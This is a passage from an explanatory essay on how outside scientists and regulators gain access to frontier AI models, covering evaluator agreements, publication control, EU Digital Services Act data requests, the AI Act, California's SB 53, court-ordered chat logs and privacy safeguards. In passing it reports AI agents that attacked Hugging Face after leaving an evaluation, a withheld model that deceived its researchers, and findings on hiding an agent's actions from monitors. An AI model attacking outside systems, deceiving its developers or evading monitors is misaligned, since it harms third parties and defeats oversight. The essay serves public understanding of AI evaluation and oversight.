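Sydney Von Arx, whose group analysed the agents' messages on the German wiki, objects that none of the assessors can read employees' Slack messages. She thinks employees help outsiders notice what they would otherwise miss. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

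The question has become more sensitive because OpenAI, before announcing the four agreements, dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the outside investigators' technical contact. According to Mowshowitz, the ostensible reason was that they had inappropriately shared information during an outside collaboration on safety. He leaves open whether the dismissals were justified.

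The three researchers argue that the new agreements make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. Korbak calls Altman's promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wants to abandon. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, says that in the week he left he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, and that nobody could explain to him why this was still necessary. The public cannot judge the dismissals without knowing what the three shared. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing them, its remaining employees may now be more cautious with outside evaluators.

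### Control over publication

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

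Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve their reports. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

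The later agreements partly support OpenAI's reply. The company may not ask Apollo Research to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are better than those for the summer's test of OpenAI's monitoring software. After that test, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared ten weeks later. The two groups could not say independently what OpenAI had redacted.

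Transluce controls its report, subject to similar redactions, and will disclose which access requests OpenAI refused. However, it is not allowed to publish results about models that exist only inside the company, so if Transluce discovers serious deception in one, the public may not hear of it. Transluce will give the full report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on it. Other outsiders can already query the released models that the public report will cover, but without access to the internal tests and reasoning.

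### Trade secrets, theft and dangerous details

Developers justify these restrictions partly by the danger of theft and leaks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven risks of outside access, including theft of the model, tampering, stolen passwords and accounts that remain open after an evaluation ends. The report, which Google supported, draws on three workshops with evaluators, developers and security specialists. It rates each risk separately for different kinds of access, since someone who can only send queries cannot directly copy the weights.

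The companies also fear that evaluators could take what they learn to a rival. According to Reuters, they have discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That ban would protect secrets but make assessments harder to staff, because few people have the necessary skills. Information a company considers a trade secret may also be what readers need to judge a risk. Details of how a model was trained, for example, could help a competitor and also explain why the model deceives people.

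Some findings could also help attackers if published, such as instructions for hiding an agent's actions from OpenAI's monitors. This risk justifies delaying publication only until the company fixes the weakness, whereas a trade secret may stay valuable for years.

Evaluators can reduce the risk of theft by working on the developer's premises. In the test of OpenAI's monitors, the researchers had an escort and used company devices that never left the building. GovAI argues that working on site can therefore give evaluators deeper access with stronger security. This arrangement also makes them more dependent on the company's equipment and staff.

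The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tried another design with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. AVERI and Google approved the code that would run the test. Their hardware could prove which code was running.
2. AVERI's questions and Google's weights entered a secure enclave, a protected part of Google's computers, in encrypted form.
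3. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers.

The technology let Google keep its weights secret and AVERI keep its questions secret, so Google could not prepare the model for the questions. But AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence, and nobody published a safety score for the model, so other scientists had no result to examine.

### A government review that scientists cannot see

Developers can also give governments access to models without giving scientists access. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for reviewing certain powerful models before their wider release. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government showed the framework to a select group of technology companies but did not publish it. Smaller companies and developers of open models were generally left out of the discussions. More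 than two dozen organisations from the political left and right asked for the framework's release, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it.

Government reviewers may discover a dangerous ability before the public is exposed to it. But an outside scientist who does not know what the reviewers test, or what result would worry them, cannot tell how much a model's passing result means. The government could publish its general criteria without revealing any developer's model weights or the exact test questions.

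President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. Reuters reports that the one-page document calls for independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work. The companies and evaluators therefore still have to negotiate the terms themselves.

### Who chooses the question and who can repeat the test

An invited evaluator can see things that no water sample reveals, such as an agent's reasoning before an attack. The scientist with the water sample has more freedom:

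| | Jensen's study of PCBs | The Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the question? | Jensen | OpenAI and the investigators |
| Who selected the evidence? | Jensen | OpenAI, partly at the investigators' request |
| Could the company remove details from the report? | No | Yes, if they were not public |
| Who could repeat the study? | Any laboratory with the right equipment | Only people OpenAI admits |

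The freedom to change the question matters because scientists often find hazards they were not looking for, as Jensen and the team that road-tested Volkswagen's cars did. METR has some of this freedom under its new agreement, which lets it set its own priorities within the chosen training run. The Hugging Face investigators had agreed not to pursue other targets of the same agents. Von Arx and her colleagues had no such agreement and could follow the traces of other OpenAI agents from one public website to the next.

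Repeating the research is a harder problem. When Monsanto disputed Jensen's results, other people could catch and test more fish. If OpenAI or a critic disputed METR's account of why the agents attacked, another laboratory could not read the roughly 1,300 transcripts without OpenAI's consent. It also could not run the main model again while that model remains inaccessible.

OpenAI could partly solve this by giving the same transcripts to a second team with no stake in the first team's conclusions. The four organisations it has now invited do not check each other's work in this way, because each has its own task. Goyal and colleagues contrast such arrangements, in which a few evaluators see a great deal, with a larger group of auditors who have less access but more independence. These auditors could repeat each other's tests on released models, but they would still need the developer's permission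 or a legal right to check findings about unreleased ones.

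## Access that the law gives to outsiders

When a scientist has a legal right of access, a regulator or a court settles any dispute with the developer. Few laws give scientists a right of access to AI systems. Most give information to officials instead. One group of proposals would protect scientists from punishment but would not give them any new evidence.

### Protection for people who test public models

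Anyone who opens an account with a chatbot or image generator accepts terms of service that often forbid attempts to get around the model's safeguards, even though a safety test may require such attempts. Midjourney, for example, closed the account of Reid Southen, a film artist, after he showed that its image generator could produce near-copies of film stills.

Southen co-wrote *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a March 2024 proposal with 23 authors, led by Shayne Longpre of MIT. It proposes that developers promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and report the flaws they find responsibly (a legal safe harbour), and not to close their accounts (a technical safe harbour). Under the technical safe harbour, an independent body such as a university could vouch for researchers or hear their appeals.

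The proposal had some effect on company policy. OpenAI extended its promise to security researchers so that it also covered some research on model safety. In January 2026 HackerOne, which organises rewards for finding software flaws, published a standard safe-harbour promise that AI companies can adopt. But these promises are voluntary, so a company that dislikes a finding can change its policy.

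Researchers also sought an exemption from the US copyright law against bypassing technical locks on software, to cover people who test generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Librarian of Congress rejected the petition in October 2024, after the Copyright Office found that the obstacles to this testing came mainly from terms of service and account bans. An exemption would not have obliged companies to keep anyone's account open. The government reviews such exemptions every three years, so the next decisions are due in 2027.

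A safe harbour would reduce the legal risk of looking for faults in released models and of repeating someone else's test. A chemist on a public riverbank already has this protection. The safe harbour would not let a tester see anything that an ordinary customer cannot.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) goes further because it can require a company to hand over internal data. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, reports that ChatGPT's declared audience is 159.1 million a month.

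OpenAI has four months from the notification to comply. The Commission gives the deadline as "by January 2027", and *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act* (Erkul Dayanc, 2026) gives it as the end of December 2026. From then on, the company must assess and reduce what the law calls systemic risks, including risks to children, elections and users' mental well-being. Outside researchers can request data to study the same risks.

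It is unclear how much of ChatGPT this covers. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT can do this, but many conversations never involve a web search. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the 159.1 million are only those ChatGPT users who use the search function. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and does not appear to have separated its functions in the designation.

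The Commission's designation of Snapchat is a precedent for a narrow reading, because it covered the social network and not the messaging service. The main argument for a broad reading is that a designated company must also assess risks from systems related to its service, and the same model writes ChatGPT's search answers and its other answers. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission can investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and, "where applicable", related systems, which doesn't settle which reading is correct.

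The answer matters for research on mental health. On a narrow reading, a scientist could study which websites ChatGPT cites when someone searches for help with depression, but perhaps not the months of conversation in which Sophie Rottenberg confided in it. The broad reading fits the Act's purpose better, since the risks it lists include harm to users' mental well-being. Search and conversation are also hard to separate, because ChatGPT may search the web for one message and not for the next.

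### What researchers can request

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two kinds of access:

| | Article 40(4) | Article 40(12) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Vetted researchers at a research organisation | Other researchers without commercial interests, including those at non-profits |
| What they obtain | Data held inside the company | Data that the public can already see on the service |
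| Who decides first | A national regulator | The company |

Under both, the research must concern systemic risks in the EU, but according to *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14*, researchers can in principle be based anywhere. An American scientist could therefore ask for ChatGPT's data to study such risks.

Article 40(4) is the more useful provision for counting harm in a population. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which contains the detailed rules, lists examples of what researchers may request. They were written mainly with social media in mind, but several match what outsiders lack in studies of chatbots:

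- Histories of what individual users saw and did could show how much each person used a chatbot.
- Logs of changes to the systems that moderate content could help date a change in how ChatGPT handles dangerous messages.
- Results of experiments on new features could show whether reminders to take a break make people stop.

The company must also explain the data it provides, for example with codebooks, and may not restrict which software researchers use to analyse the data. It must publish a catalogue of available data, but researchers may ask for data that the catalogue omits. Otherwise, a company could hide a record by not listing it. Someone still has to suspect that the record exists in order to ask for it, as with the chemicals on the West Virginia farm.

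### How an application works

An application for ChatGPT's data will go through these steps:

1. The researcher applies through an EU website, either to the regulator in her own country or directly to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. The Irish regulator makes the decision in both cases, because OpenAI's main EU establishment is in Ireland.
2. She shows that she belongs to a research organisation and has no commercial interest in the project. She also discloses her funding, explains why she needs the data and how she will protect them, and promises to publish her results free of charge.
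3. Within 80 working days, the regulator either sends the company a formal request or gives the researcher its reasons for refusing. It can take longer in justified cases.
4. The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can say that it does not have the data, or that sharing them would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. The regulator has another 15 days to decide.
5. If the company still objects, it can propose mediation at its own expense. The regulator need not take part, and its decision stands if mediation fails.

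Under the rules, commercial reasons do not automatically justify a company's refusal to share data, but they can change how researchers get it, for example by adding security requirements. An invited evaluator has no comparable protection, since a developer can turn down a request without giving anyone a reason.

The procedure is slow for a product that changes as often as ChatGPT. An application submitted in the first week of January 2027 would normally get a decision in late April or early May. If the company used every stage of the procedure, its request for changes could add about a month and mediation as many as 65 working days, for a total of more than seven months. By then OpenAI might have withdrawn the model that prompted the application. The researcher could still study what the old model had done if the company had kept the records.

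### The first applications

Researchers have been able to apply for other companies' data since 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect, but the early results were poor. Coimisiún na Meán had found plenty of interest that spring, when 116 researchers answered its survey on data access.

Catalina Goanta, Anda Iamnitchi and a colleague applied for TikTok data as soon as the application website opened. They wanted to know whether paid influencers and live streams had unfairly promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They received a rejection on 19 February 2026 for failing five of the seven conditions, although two of the three applicants had taken part in a pilot project on this procedure (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026, *If at first you don't succeed*).

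Some of the failures were technical. The team did not prove that its members worked for universities, because it sent documents in a language that is not official in Ireland. The regulator also wanted more detail on data security, the period the data would cover and what the team would publish. Goanta and Iamnitchi had written the application like a research grant proposal. They now advise others to treat it as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. A large university can probably do this more easily than a small non-profit.

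*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) reports that regulators across the EU had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026. The next day, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quoted a Commission official as saying that nobody had yet obtained access. PPC Land reports that applicants had withdrawn six of the eight applications filed in Germany by the end of 2025.

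At least one project may have got further since. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study whether AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's search results, draw readers away from news sites. AlgorithmWatch's own account describes only the request for access, which it filed in the first week of the new rules. Others might ask a similar question about ChatGPT, so the outcome will be an early sign of how well the right of access works for AI products.

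### Public data and the dispute with X

Researchers have had more success with Article 40(12), partly because they could go to court. On 17 February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, free API access with no volume limits until 30 June. The group wanted to study risks to the Hungarian elections (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*). The researchers got a remedy without having to wait for a regulator to punish the company.

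The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for making it too hard for researchers to get public data. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to improve. Samuel (2026) reports in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* that X must provide enough free access through its API and say in its terms of service that eligible researchers may collect public data automatically. These requirements are close to a legally binding safe harbour.

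Samuel doubts that X will keep its promises. A collection of researchers' correspondence with the company shows that none of them had received direct access and that some had faced repeated rounds of questions. The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance* adds that the board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient. An outside audit is due after six months.

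Article 40(12) may do less for research on ChatGPT than it has done for research on X, because most conversations with ChatGPT, unlike posts on X, are visible only to the user. The article might cover the answers and sources that ChatGPT's search function gives to anyone who asks. If so, researchers could argue that OpenAI is not allowed to ban them for collecting those answers automatically. Nobody has yet tested this argument, and even if it succeeded, researchers would not get access to other people's conversations.

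### Powers that belong to regulators

Officials can obtain evidence that scientists have no right to see. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

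The Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the Commission a formal alert if it suspects a model poses a serious risk in the EU, and an alert can lead to an evaluation. An outside scientist who finds a worrying fault in a public model could take it to the panel, and officials could then examine the model in ways she could not. However, the panel advises the Commission under rules of confidentiality, and its members cannot use these powers to pursue their own questions and publish what they find.

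The Act also generally does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission can look into how a developer made a model it sells, but the Act may not cover a model that the company keeps in-house.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Goyal and colleagues explain that the definition covers only death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began in an evaluation, so it reportedly did not count. Developers should not have to report every bad behaviour they deliberately provoke in a test, but exempting evaluations makes little sense once a model has left the test and entered another organisation's computers.

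Even with a wider definition, the incident reports would mainly inform officials. They are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027. SB 53 may help outsiders more by protecting employees who report serious dangers. In the Volkswagen case, an employee explained to regulators what they could not learn from road tests.

Some laws give access to auditors. Illinois has passed an audit law, and Goyal and colleagues mention federal bills that would require audits of frontier developers. Congress has not passed the proposed federal FRONTIER Act. An audit can uncover a hazard that no outsider would have found, but because these laws give access only to the auditor, other scientists learn only what the auditor is allowed to publish and cannot repeat the work.

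These powers are still valuable, because it is harder for a company to refuse an official who can fine it than an academic researcher. But regulators can ask the wrong question or fail to notice what is missing, as NIOSH did with vinyl chloride in 1973. Independent scientists could catch such mistakes only if they could see the same evidence as the regulators.

### Chat logs in court

Courts can also order a company to hand over data. The largest known disclosure of ChatGPT conversations came from an ongoing copyright lawsuit by *The New York Times* and other publishers against OpenAI. In November 2025 a judge in New York ordered the company to give the publishers 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that this would invade its users' privacy and that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. A second judge upheld the order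 in January 2026.

The conversations are a random sample from about two years of use, and outsiders lack such a sample when they try to estimate how often a fault occurs. If ChatGPT gave a certain kind of harmful answer in one conversation in a million, the sample would contain about 20 examples. But only the two sides' lawyers and experts may examine it, and only for the lawsuit, so a psychiatrist who wanted to search it for delusions would have no right to do so.

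Court orders are an unreliable way to detect hazards because they depend on someone suing, on what the dispute is about and on whether the judge keeps the evidence secret. A settlement before trial can close the files for good. It can also produce new evidence, as in the PFOA case, where DuPont's settlement paid for a large health survey. Families who blame chatbots for a death could ask for something similar, such as an independent study of the company's logs, but this would come only after people had been harmed.

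### What privacy protection costs

The most serious objection to opening usage data is that it would expose users. People tell chatbots things they hide from their families and doctors, and they have not agreed to let scientists read these conversations. Removing names is not enough, because a long conversation may mention a job, an illness and a town that together identify one person. If people expect strangers to read their messages, some may stop asking for help.

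The EU rules deal with this objection case by case. An applicant who wants personal data must state a legal basis for using them and show that she has assessed the risks. The regulator can require a secure processing environment, a computer system in which researchers analyse the data without taking a copy. The operator of the system limits each researcher to the approved data and logs what she does. The operator must also provide enough computing power for the project, so that the company cannot make the access useless by supplying a slow machine.

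These safeguards make the research harder to check. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect contracts to forbid researchers from sharing the data with anyone outside the team, including journal reviewers. A rival laboratory would have to apply for access itself, and the company might have deleted the data by then. The regulator could reduce this problem by requiring the company to keep the data for a second team.

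Removing identities also prevents researchers from linking conversations to medical records, which they must do to find out whether heavy users become ill more often. A trusted organisation could match the two sets of records and then replace the names with codes. But for a time it would hold people's conversations together with their diagnoses, and a leak of both would be worse than a leak of either alone.

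A stricter method is to let researchers run software on the conversations and show them only the totals, as OpenAI did in its study with MIT. But the totals would be less credible if no one were allowed to read any conversations, because clinicians could not check a sample to measure the software's error rate.

Even totals can reveal something about a person in a small group. Differential privacy, which the US Census Bureau used for the 2020 census, protects people by adding a random error to each published count. In a common version, the typical size of the error (its standard deviation) is

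error = √2 ÷ ε

where a smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, the error is about 14. It would make no difference to a count of 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning, but it could make a count of 20 teenagers in one city look like six or 34. The method works for large groups and can hide a rare harm.

No single safeguard suits every question, so access could depend on what a researcher needs to know. Totals with random noise added could be available to everyone, and a few clinicians could read small samples in a secure environment. Privacy justifies these conditions, but it is a weak reason to refuse all access, since the developer already holds the conversations and analyses them for its own purposes. The privacy objection is much weaker for users who agree to donate their logs.

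### Models that no scientist has a right to study

None of these laws gives a scientist the right to study an unreleased model. Article 40 applies to services that people use, so it might cover an experiment on ChatGPT's customers but not an unreleased model. The AI Act and SB 53 give powers and reports to officials. Embedded evaluators can work with unreleased models, but only with the developer's consent.

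Many released products are also outside Article 40. PPC Land lists only Google Search and Bing as designated search engines besides ChatGPT. An AI companion with a few million users falls far below the threshold of 45 million, although its users may be more emotionally dependent on it than most people are on ChatGPT. The number of users is a poor guide to how badly each one might be harmed.

Article 40 lets vetted researchers request a service's data, but its rules don't clearly entitle them to a model's weights or to a copy of a model that the company has withdrawn. A researcher might learn from the logs that an old version of ChatGPT had encouraged delusions, but she could not run that version again to find out why.

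The law gives outsiders the least access to evidence about models that companies withhold, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back after the model deceived its researchers. California could demand a report if the deception met the state's definition of an incident, and an invited evaluator might see the test records. A university scientist would still need OpenAI's permission to find out how often the model had lied or whether a different test would have given the same result.
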